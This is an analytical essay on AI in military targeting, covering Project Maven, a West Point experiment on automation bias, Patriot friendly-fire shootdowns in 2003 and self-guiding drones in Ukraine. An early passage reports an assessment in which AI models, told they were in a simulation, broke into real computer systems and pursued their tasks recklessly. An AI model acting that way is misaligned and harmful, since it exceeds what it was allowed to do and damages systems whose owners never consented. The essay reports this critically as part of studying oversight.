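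How serious this failure is depends on what information the model was given. If the file listed the building as part of a naval base, the model accepted a false record, as human reviewers did for years at Minab. If the file clearly showed a school, the failure is much worse. Either way, the 70 per cent figure does not estimate how often a military system would select a school, because the test covered only one kind of site and left out the rest of the targeting process.

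The result suggests an easy safeguard. Staff could run the same case five times and, if the answers differ, send the target to a person with time to look. If the model is wrong on a case 70 per cent of the time and the runs are independent, the chance of five matching wrong answers is about 17 per cent (0.7 to the fifth power). At least one run would disagree with the others roughly 83 per cent of the time. Real runs share a model and a file, so their errors may repeat more often than this, and the method can't catch a mistake the model makes every time.

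An assessment that Anthropic published in September 2026 provides evidence of a related weakness outside warfare. It covers several incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

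The closest parallel in targeting is a model that accepts the premise of a request and explains away evidence against it. If a planner says a compound is a base, the model might dismiss a playground in the latest image as irrelevant. Exercises carry a more literal version of the risk. Scarlet Dragon uses Maven itself, so an assistant could misjudge whether a strike is practice or real.

The comparison is limited because the models in Anthropic's tests could act on their own for long stretches, whereas a Maven assistant is supposed to advise a person who approves the strike. The incidents are also too few to establish how often such errors occur, but they show that a capable model can have the correct evidence available and still act on the wrong premise. Giving Maven's models more data therefore won't necessarily prevent these errors.

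### The commanders' case for AI

Several retired commanders support this use of AI, citing the limits of targeting without it. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, favours using AI in target selection. He told Task & Purpose that his forces were often "leaving a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, has said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software collects the data, analysts can spend far more time on judgment.

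David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who was the principal attack planner for the 1991 Gulf War air campaign, wants AI to support the kill chain, not control it. He argues that automation is old and that what matters is whether commanders and operators keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Admiral Cooper of Central Command has said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

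The commanders also worry about falling behind. Ross Coffman, a retired general who helped lead Army Futures Command, says that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are trying to replace human decisions with AI. He describes sensors that detect movement and automatically trigger a weapon. If he is right, American staff may have little time to respond in a future war. That is a reason to prepare faster processes, but not to skip checks on stationary targets such as buildings.

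Their strongest argument is that the same software can look for civilians. Palantir's Collateral Concern Check searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian sites. It always checks the global no-strike list, and users can add other sources and require several checks during planning. Another Palantir program, Target Workbench, can use AI to scan news reports, photographs, videos, social media posts and aid workers' documents for signs of civilians. A targeting officer confirms or rejects each finding, and later checks can use the confirmed ones.

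No human team could read all that material for hundreds of targets a day. Palantir's engineers acknowledge that the no-strike list can also be out of date, so a recent photograph of children outside a building might be the only sign that civilians use it. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian deaths, thinks AI could help armed forces harm fewer civilians. She suggests using it to predict how a weapon would damage water or power systems, accounting for local terrain and building materials.

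Better evidence about civilians could also help commanders act. Planners told Deptula in 2015 that approval for a strike in Syria could take more than 45 days, because some targets required certainty that no civilian would be harmed. He recalls that restrictive rules in Afghanistan made US forces pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asks how many people died as a result. A tool that could quickly confirm that a house held no civilians might prevent such deaths, but it would also allow more strikes, which could cancel the gain.

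The results from these tools depend heavily on the search radius, data sources and number of checks that users choose. A 100-metre search won't find a school 150 metres away. Doubling the radius would find it, but would also quadruple the search area and probably produce many more alerts for staff to clear. A headquarters short of time therefore has a reason to keep the radius small, much as officers in Gaza had a reason to lower Lavender's threshold. Neither Palantir's demonstration nor the commanders' testimony includes a measured reduction in civilian deaths.

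Deptula himself would not use the civilian-harm tools in a war with China. He expects such a war to involve thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day, and thinks the most important would be deep bunkers far from civilians. The Iran war casts doubt on the assumption that important targets would be far from civilians. US forces struck more than 300 targets a day there, and at Minab the school shared a block with a naval base. A defence official who spoke anonymously to Air & Space Forces Magazine took the opposite view to Deptula's and warned that using speed as an advantage puts civilians at much higher risk.

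Khlaaf rejects the distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons, arguing that the two differ little in practice if officers default to the software's recommendations. She adds that Anthropic considers its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and that they must therefore be too unreliable for decision support as well.

That second step assumes that the human check adds nothing. If people reliably catch bad advice, a model unfit to fire a weapon may still be fit to suggest options. Khlaaf's accuracy figures for Maven, 30 to 50 per cent, also appear to measure older image recognition rather than language models. But her point about time is hard to answer. An officer who has 72 seconds to read a fluent summary from the system that ranked the target mostly can't exercise the judgment that Deptula wants to protect, though one with an hour and a second source can.

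## Human approval: the West Point experiment on trust in algorithms

Officials who defend AI in targeting usually point to the person who approves the attack. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, expressed confidence that a human is in the loop during strikes. Admiral Cooper gave the same assurance in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! and added that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Both men may be right that a human decides, but that doesn't show how often the person would catch a wrong recommendation.

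Researchers have seldom measured trust in algorithms among military personnel. The most direct attempt is *What is Human in Judgment?*, in which Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin tested cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, where Samotin works. They found cadets were less likely than the public to follow an algorithm's bad advice, and they suggest that training may be the reason. The difference between the groups looks real, but the evidence that training caused it is much weaker. An officer approving targets in a war also faces a harder task than the cadets did.

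### Ten aircraft and an adviser

In May 2025 the director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey in return for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course total. The researchers compared their answers with those from an identical experiment that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They used only the 702 people from that experiment who were 25 or younger and, like the cadets, had attended university.

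Participants used a guide to compare an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail shape and decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They practised on five images without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. Ten test images followed, five easier and five harder, with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

Each test image involved the same steps:

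1. The participant labelled the aircraft friendly or enemy.
2. A supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, recommended an answer.
3. The participant read that this adviser had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.
4. The participant kept the first answer or changed it.

The researchers randomised the type of adviser, the description of its testing and whether its advice was right. In a further condition, participants received no advice and moved on to the next image without a chance to change their answer.

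### Two percentages for the same result

The researchers counted it as automation bias when a participant switched their answer to match an AI's wrong advice. They used only the five easier images, which showed enough of the aircraft for a participant to check the advice by eye.

| Easier images with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the wrong answer after wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
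| Did not switch after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second row are low because the totals include all trials, and the advice was right in about half of them. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it in 20 of roughly 258 trials, or 7.8 per cent, and the public did so in 143 of roughly 796, or 18 per cent.

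The last row comes from a regression, a statistical model that compares the two groups while adjusting for other differences between them. It uses only trials with wrong advice, so its results are close to the recalculated figures and about twice those in the second row. These higher percentages better reflect how people respond to bad advice, which cadets followed about one time in 12. The margins of error, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the cadets made only 20 such errors.

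Even 8.3 per cent understates how often wrong advice ended in a wrong identification, which is the outcome that matters to a commander. A participant whose first answer was already wrong would receive wrong advice that agreed with it, keep the answer, and not count as a case of automation bias. On the practice images, cadets labelled 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. If their first answers in the test were equally accurate, then of every 100 cadets who received wrong advice, 23 would have started with the same mistake and about 8 more would have switched to it, so roughly 31 would have given a wrong final answer. This is only an illustration, because the practice images had no time limit.

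A more serious problem is that the figures for rejecting right advice probably include everyone who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. *What is Human in Judgment?* describes these refusals as algorithm aversion and finds it far more common than automation bias in both groups. But if about half of the trials had right advice, the cadets' 229 refusals would mean that they rejected right advice nearly nine times in ten, and the public's 718 refusals give the same rate. People probably did not distrust the adviser that much.

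The researchers say they looked for cases where the AI's advice contradicted a cadet's first answer, but their totals are too large for that. With 236 cadets, five easier images each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the cadet, and the table has 516. The researchers concede that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

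So the experiment provides little evidence about algorithm aversion. The groups could even differ despite their nearly identical figures. Cadets were better at the task and probably had fewer wrong first answers to correct, so a similar rate of switching to right advice would mean that they were more willing to accept it when their first answer was wrong. The paper's conclusion that curing one bias doesn't automatically cure the other may well be true, but these counts are weak evidence for it.

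### Training, skill or selection

The public got 52 per cent of the practice images right, about what they would have got by guessing between the two possible answers. Many of them had little reason to prefer their own answer to that of a teammate who had supposedly been tested extensively, so switching was reasonable. The cadets had learned the task, so they could see that the advice was wrong. On this view, the experiment partly measures participants' ability to tell the aircraft apart.

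The regression partly addresses this objection. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge and experience of AI, and attitudes to AI, the odds that a cadet would follow wrong advice were still about 60 per cent lower. But five practice images are a crude test of skill. Someone who guessed on all five would get at least four right about 19 per cent of the time, and would then look as skilled as a typical cadet. A longer practice round would have separated skill from caution more convincingly.

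The researchers point to West Point's teaching on AI and high-stakes decisions as a likely reason for the cadets' performance, though they say the experiment can't prove it. One of their results counts against the AI part of that explanation. Cadets scored 0.41 on a 0-to-1 index of AI background, compared with 0.25 for the public, but the index did not predict who followed bad advice once the regression controlled for whether a person was a cadet.

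Other differences could explain the gap. West Point selects its students, and people who apply to become officers may be more careful than other students, or may take a survey from their own course director more seriously. All the cadets attended an American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries. The public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the cadets took it three years later. People's opinions of AI could easily affect whether they change their first answer, although the researchers are right that identifying an aircraft from its wings doesn't depend on knowing about new technology. To test the training explanation, researchers could give the same task to new cadets and to cadets about to graduate, or assign some cadets at random to a course on AI errors.

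*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn's original nine-country study, suggests that training could matter. People with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards rejecting its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to follow it too readily, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The West Point regression tests for a steady rise or fall with AI background, so it could miss this pattern. If the pattern also holds for military software, a short introductory course might make a wary officer overconfident. Many of Maven's users are new to it and could be at that stage.

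Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. The matched public sample hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. *What is Human in Judgment?* treats the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, since officers should rely more on equipment that has passed its tests.

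In the experiment, though, both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong, so the descriptions gave the cadets no useful information, but the cadets believed them anyway. In Gaza, officers heard that Lavender's list had been 90 per cent accurate in a sample check. The officers who took test results seriously may have been the most influenced by that figure, whether or not it was accurate.

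### What the experiment left out

The cadets gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven sees a labelled box on the image from the start, and a reviewer usually receives a target that the software has already nominated. People who have just given an answer have a reason to defend it, so the experiment probably understates how often people would accept a wrong label that appears first. A targeting cell could hide the software's label until an analyst has recorded an opinion, at least for a sample of targets. This would take time, but it would also record how often analysts and the software disagree.

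All the reported errors come from images in which participants could verify the answer. The researchers excluded the harder images because some hid an identifying feature entirely, so participants could not tell whether the advice was right. That was sensible for measuring bias, but many military decisions resemble the excluded images. For instance, even a careful officer could not tell from the 20-second voice check on names from Lavender whether a man was a fighter.

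The experiment also could not test missed alerts, in which software fails to flag a person or building, because participants always had to look at an aircraft and label it. The researchers acknowledge this gap and suggest that later experiments measure such omissions.

The survey took a typical cadet 12 minutes, and nobody's life depended on the answers. Under the Army's goal for Maven, an officer would have 72 seconds per decision, hour after hour. That is more time than the cadets had for each aircraft, but a targeting decision involves far more than checking the shape of a wing. Fatigue, interruptions and pressure from superiors could all make a reviewer more likely to accept a recommendation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that automation bias is strongest where autonomy is most useful. That is plausible, because staff most want software when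 they have too much to read, which is also when they have the least time to check it, but a ten-image survey can't settle how large the effect is.

Cadets are also not yet officers. They will join the Army as second lieutenants, and it may be years before any of them approves a target. *What is Human in Judgment?* calls for similar experiments with sergeants, mid-career officers and other services. Experience might help, because an older officer has seen equipment fail, but it could hurt if that officer has used a system for years without a serious mistake.

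Existing studies of military personnel mostly measure attitudes. According to the paper, work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, published between 2024 and 2025, shows that some military groups trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about how forces should use and oversee it. Lushenko told Small Wars Journal (2026) that tools such as Maven have been strong assets but need guidelines on their use and on who is accountable for misuse. An officer can hold these views and still approve a bad target at the end of a long shift, so attitude surveys can't replace tests of what officers do.

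According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that the West Point paper cites, the designs that best reduce automation bias make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Software that explains its recommendations can increase misplaced trust if the explanations are too simple or take a lot of effort to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. A link to the original photograph, with its date, would at least give the officer something to check.

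### How reliable software makes people less watchful

An operator's vigilance also depends on how reliable the software has been. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. People who almost never see a mistake probably learn that checking is a waste of time.

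An officer who spends 72 seconds on each recommendation would get a wrong one about every 12 minutes if the software were wrong one time in ten, but only about every 20 hours of reviewing if it were wrong one time in a thousand.

More accurate software can still be safer, as some invented figures show.

| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Share the reviewer misses | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
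| Unreliable software, alert reviewer | 10% | 20% | 2 in 100 |
| Reliable software, inattentive reviewer | 1% | 80% | 0.8 in 100 |
| The same reviewer after conditions change | 10% | 80% | 8 in 100 |

Fewer wrong targets get through in the second row than in the first only because the software makes fewer errors, which more than offsets the reviewer's loss of attention. In the third row, distribution shift has raised the error rate, as snow did for Maven's detectors in Ukraine, but the reviewer still checks as little as when the software was reliable. Four times as many wrong targets now get through as with the unreliable software in the first row. A command that relied on human approval to protect against errors in unfamiliar conditions would have lost most of that protection without noticing.

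Commanders could check for this by planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch. They could do this in exercises or in a part of the review that can't lead to a strike. The planted errors would also give reviewers a reason to stay alert. The rate at which reviewers reject real recommendations is less informative, because a low rate could mean either excellent software or careless review.

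### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

People can also fail to use correct information from a machine. On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* uses the case to show that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

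The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, gives a more complicated account. Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, but its recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting the kind of identification code that civilian aircraft use. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a military code, and they took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The investigators concluded that the system had worked as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort what it showed.

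This makes the Vincennes a poor example of algorithm aversion, since the crew misread or misreported accurate data and had no machine judgment to reject. It does show that the people deciding can believe the opposite of what their ship's screens correctly show. The captain had only minutes and depended on what others in a crowded control room told him. The later review recommended making altitude easier to read on the ship's main displays, which would have helped with the mistake about the descent.

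Modern software could warn that a climbing aircraft with a civilian code is probably an airliner. On the Vincennes, such a warning might have saved 290 people if the crew had believed it. The same trust would have been dangerous for the Patriot missile crews of 2003, whose system misidentified friendly aircraft. Training operators to trust the software more, or to trust it less, would therefore fix one of these failures at the risk of making the other more likely. Operators need to know which readings a system tends to get wrong.

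### Approval without control

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions among its concerns. The witnesses included Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

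Training is the usual remedy proposed, and governments have already adopted it as policy. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel to understand their systems' capabilities and limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The West Point results are encouraging. If training accounts for even part of the gap between 8 and 18 per cent, it is worthwhile, and it costs little compared with the software.

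But training changes only the officer, and the witnesses' objection also applies to the officer's working conditions. A well-trained reviewer with 14 seconds and no second source has little chance to use the training, and no course would have let a junior Israeli officer change the procedure for checking Lavender's names.

Human judgment can also go wrong without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting a machine make the decision in close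 ground combat, where he thinks software lacks the judgment to read a person's intentions.

His account suggests that a human veto is not a sufficient safeguard by itself. Ramos had the authority to hold fire and several sources to consult, but the sources agreed with each other and were wrong. AI software that looks for disagreement between sources would be more useful here than software that adds support for the same conclusion. However, a platoon leader who sees no warning may assume that the feeds are consistent when the system has only failed to detect the conflict.

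Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that two Democrats and a Republican introduced a bill in Congress in July. The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), the bill's text from the office of Rep. Don Beyer, calls for human oversight or approval of any decision to use an AI-enabled system for an intentionally lethal purpose. For the first five years, a commander or operator would also have to verify the system's targets with a secondary source or data.

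That requirement would give the person approving a strike something to compare with the recommendation, as the cadets had in the wings and tail. Its value depends on what counts as a secondary source. At Minab, the official target database would have matched Maven's recommendation, because the recommendation apparently drew on it. A recent satellite image could have contradicted both if someone had checked it for the school's separate entrance and the wall between the school and the base.

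## Guidance and engagement: Patriot missiles in 2003 and self-guiding drones in Ukraine

After someone approves a target, software on the weapon increasingly handles the last part of the flight, including recognising the target. At that stage, a person has little or no time to correct a mistake.

### What the operator controls after launch

| Level of autonomy | What a person chooses | What the weapon does alone | When a person can still stop it |
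|---|---|---|---|
| Flying to coordinates | The exact place | Navigates there | Before launch, or in flight if it has a working link and can abort |
| Locking onto a chosen target | The object, on a video screen | Keeps the object in view and steers into it | Until the link fails |
| Searching for a target | A route or area and the types of object to attack | Finds a match and attacks it | Before launch, or in flight if it carries a radio |

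A weapon that flies to coordinates hits whatever is there. If the UN mission is right about Minab, the missiles that struck the school did this. Jamming satellite signals can throw such weapons off course, but it is becoming a weaker defence. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers credit the bombs' improved accuracy to modernised satellite equipment. Russia's Geran attack drones can also navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images, according to Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study, notes that American Tomahawk missiles used a version of this method in the 1980s. Stored images help a weapon determine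 its position, but they don't show who is using the target building.

For lock-on, the operator marks an object in live video, and the software looks for that object in each new frame and steers the drone towards it. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes the version on Russia's Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood. The software follows contrast and movement and can't distinguish an armoured vehicle from a bus. It doesn't need to if the operator marked the right target, but the lock could jump to another vehicle that crosses in front.

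A weapon that searches for targets on its own can use an object detector like Maven's. When an object scores above the detection threshold, the weapon can attack it, whereas Maven puts a box around it on an analyst's screen.

### The Patriot's automatic mode

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects and its computer classifies them. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that the missile then flies to a predicted meeting point, which operators can update by radio, and tracks the target with its own radar as it closes in.

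The Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space.

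Safeguard's logic suited a place with few friendly aircraft and a war in which the Army would tolerate enormous risks. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in busier and more ambiguous airspace. Although engineers had programmed its rules by hand, the mismatch resembles distribution shift in a trained model.

When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to direct each step. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army left the war confident in the system. It later cut training and staffed crews with less experienced people. Hawley argued for caution in 1992 but, by his account, had no effect.

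### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet and killed both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and their rules allowed them to do so in self-defence.

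The computer had followed its instructions. Its criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they drew on many missile models from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The RAF's board of inquiry said that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The flight profile was a poor proxy for being a missile, so the case is closer to a badly specified objective than to an error in carrying one out.

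Several checks that might have caught the mistake also failed:

- The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had a fault that its crew didn't know about. It had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning.
- The Patriot could send encrypted queries, but it didn't have the codes for a simpler, unencrypted type that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of friendly flights.
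- Training had taught the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. It hadn't focused on recognising false alarms.

The board thought if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been hard for people who believed a missile was about to hit them.

US Central Command's inquiry blamed the transponder for the misidentification. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the inquiry found no negligence and that the crew had followed the rules. The British board agreed that a working transponder would have prevented the attack, but its longer list of causes is more useful because a transponder can always fail. The Army could have tightened the criteria, trained crews to spot false alarms and made sure the battery had the codes.

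### The F/A-18

After a Patriot missile shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no missile could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April 2003, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier from central Iraq. According to Hawley, radar interference had created a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only for them to prepare, but in automatic mode the first available launcher would fire. The Patriot missile's own seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. White saw the Patriot coming and tried to dodge it, according to The National Interest's *Fact*.

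Central Command gave a different account. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), it found that two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile. Each site's report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered two launches. The accounts conflict on whether the false track came from the jet or from interference. They conflict less on the order, since the article's summary could easily have described an instruction that caused a launch as an order to launch.

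On either account, the second battery's agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two batteries with the same kind of radar and software can make the same mistake.

The case also shows that an abort control is useful only if someone discovers the mistake before impact. Everyone involved thought they were shooting at an enemy missile, but an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he hadn't aborted the Patriot in flight. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight, and Central Command eventually took no disciplinary action.

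Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the 2003 war hit allied aircraft. This count leaves out every friendly flight that the system tracked without firing, so it doesn't give the overall rate of misidentification. Some evidence suggests that false tracks were common. *60 Minutes* interviewed Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery. In a summary titled *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), he describes screens that showed missiles where there was nothing, and others that labelled American aircraft as missiles. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports a third friendly-fire incident, in which a US jet fired on a Patriot radar.

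After White's death, the Air Force required its own authorisation for every Patriot launch. This probably protected pilots, but a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission, and Hawley says the rule effectively removed the Patriot from combat. The rule was still in force in 2017. The Army also began teaching operators to question the system's classifications. Even so, similar errors kept appearing in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not go as planned.

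### Drones that continue after the link fails

Most drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link, which both sides jam. Lock-on is a response to this jamming. If a Russian Molniya drone loses its link after the operator has marked a target, it still attacks the target. CSIS reports that every mass-produced version has this feature, and that Russia launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025 alone. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) says that, until recently, lock-on after a human choice was the only large-scale use of machine vision in drone attacks. Ukraine has also fitted drones with lock-on modules.

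Measured results are scarce. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says that AI navigation can often reduce the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. If one hit is enough, the success rate per drone has risen from about 12 per cent to between 50 and 100 per cent. However, the estimate covers only missions that go well, and much of the gain may come from losing fewer drones to jamming. It also doesn't measure how often drones hit the wrong target, and neither Ukraine nor Russia appears to have published that figure.

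Manufacturers' claims need particular care. ZALA Aero, which makes Russia's Lancet drone, has credited it with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones. One Lancet operator described an AI feature that "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a strike on a naval drone told CSIS that the flight path looked more like the result of a person steering.

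Armed forces can also protect the link between drone and operator. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and commands and gives off no signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reports that such drones now make up 70 per cent of those the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The operator can watch the video and turn the drone away until the last moment. But the cable's weight reduces the explosives the drone can carry and shortens its flight. On short missions, at least, an army can keep the power to call off an attack despite jamming.

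### The V2U and the meaning of "fully autonomous"

The V2U is a Russian attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and an estimated range of 40 to 60 kilometres. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that it could search for and choose targets by itself. But according to Espreso, it also had a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card that let an operator fly it. CSIS reports that V2Us recovered that June and July had modems, while those recovered in October and November had no means of communication.

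A missing radio shows that nobody was steering the drone, but the drone could have been flying to a fixed point by comparing images of the ground rather than choosing a target. Software recovered from the wreckage is better evidence of whether it chose one. The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available object detector, on a small Nvidia computer. CSIS says the V2U recognises vehicles and people by contrast, shape and motion rather than by category, an odd description because YOLOv5 normally assigns a category to every object it detects.

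The most worrying report concerns seven V2Us in May 2025. According to CSIS, they left their planned mission after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. If the software did this, it is a serious case of a weapon searching outside the limits its users set, which is what Browne and Bailey feared. But V2Us recovered a month or two later still had modems, so a person may have redirected these seven. It is also unclear how outside observers knew the original mission. CSIS also suggests that V2Us coordinate by recognising markings on each other's wings, but describes this as an unconfirmed inference.

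CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026, states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy on the drone itself, but in the next sentence calls the V2U "fully autonomous". These statements are consistent if they apply different standards. End-to-end autonomy would mean giving a drone a goal and letting it plan the route, navigate without satellites, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike. A V2U on a preplanned route falls short of that. But a drone that flies a set route and then picks out a truck by itself would meet the US definition of an autonomous weapon system, which is the standard that matters for the safety of people near the truck.

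Opinion on whether drones still need an operator has shifted somewhat over the past year or so. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* said that AI-equipped drones still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. In September 2026 УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* still reported that the technology couldn't completely replace the operator. The Molfar study, from November, treats lock-on after link loss as established but attributes to Ukrainian intelligence the claim that Russian weapons choose their own targets.

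### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case of a drone choosing its own target came on 6 July 2026, when Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One drone killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and Meduza summarise an investigation by The New York Times.

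The drones were non-standard Molniyas with cameras and no antennas, and none of the six or so was transmitting. Investigators found an unencrypted Nvidia computer that held images of the terrain and code listing the types of object the system should recognise and attack. They believe that operators sent the drone to this particular petrol station and that the software was supposed to pick the final target, probably a propane tank. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded beside it.

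This is stronger evidence than a missing antenna, because the code shows what the software was designed to detect. But it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, and Ukraine is a party to the war. The reporters photographed the computers from two other drones, not the wreckage of the one that killed three people. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product, a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian intelligence has found the same module in a new Russian cruise missile, the Monokhrom. Finding such a module in a weapon shows only that the weapon could run this kind of software.

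If the investigators are right, the software made a plain error when it hit the building, but people put civilians at risk by choosing a petrol station in a city as the target. If the navigation had worked, the drone might have ignited a propane tank and killed more people. A tank detector also can't determine whether a station supplies an army, which could make it a lawful target, or only local drivers.

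Ukraine has also tested fully autonomous drones, according to Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. His account appears in InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). He described a one-time test in which quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator" mode that would attack any target in a set area. Piloted drones later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers there. Toggweiler, in *Ukraine*, dates the test to two years earlier, so it may predate the V2U. The evidence is thin because it comes from a company that sells drones, and the kills were inferred from the bodies found later. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says the country is also testing drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea, but no deaths from those tests have been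 reported.

### One fault in many weapons

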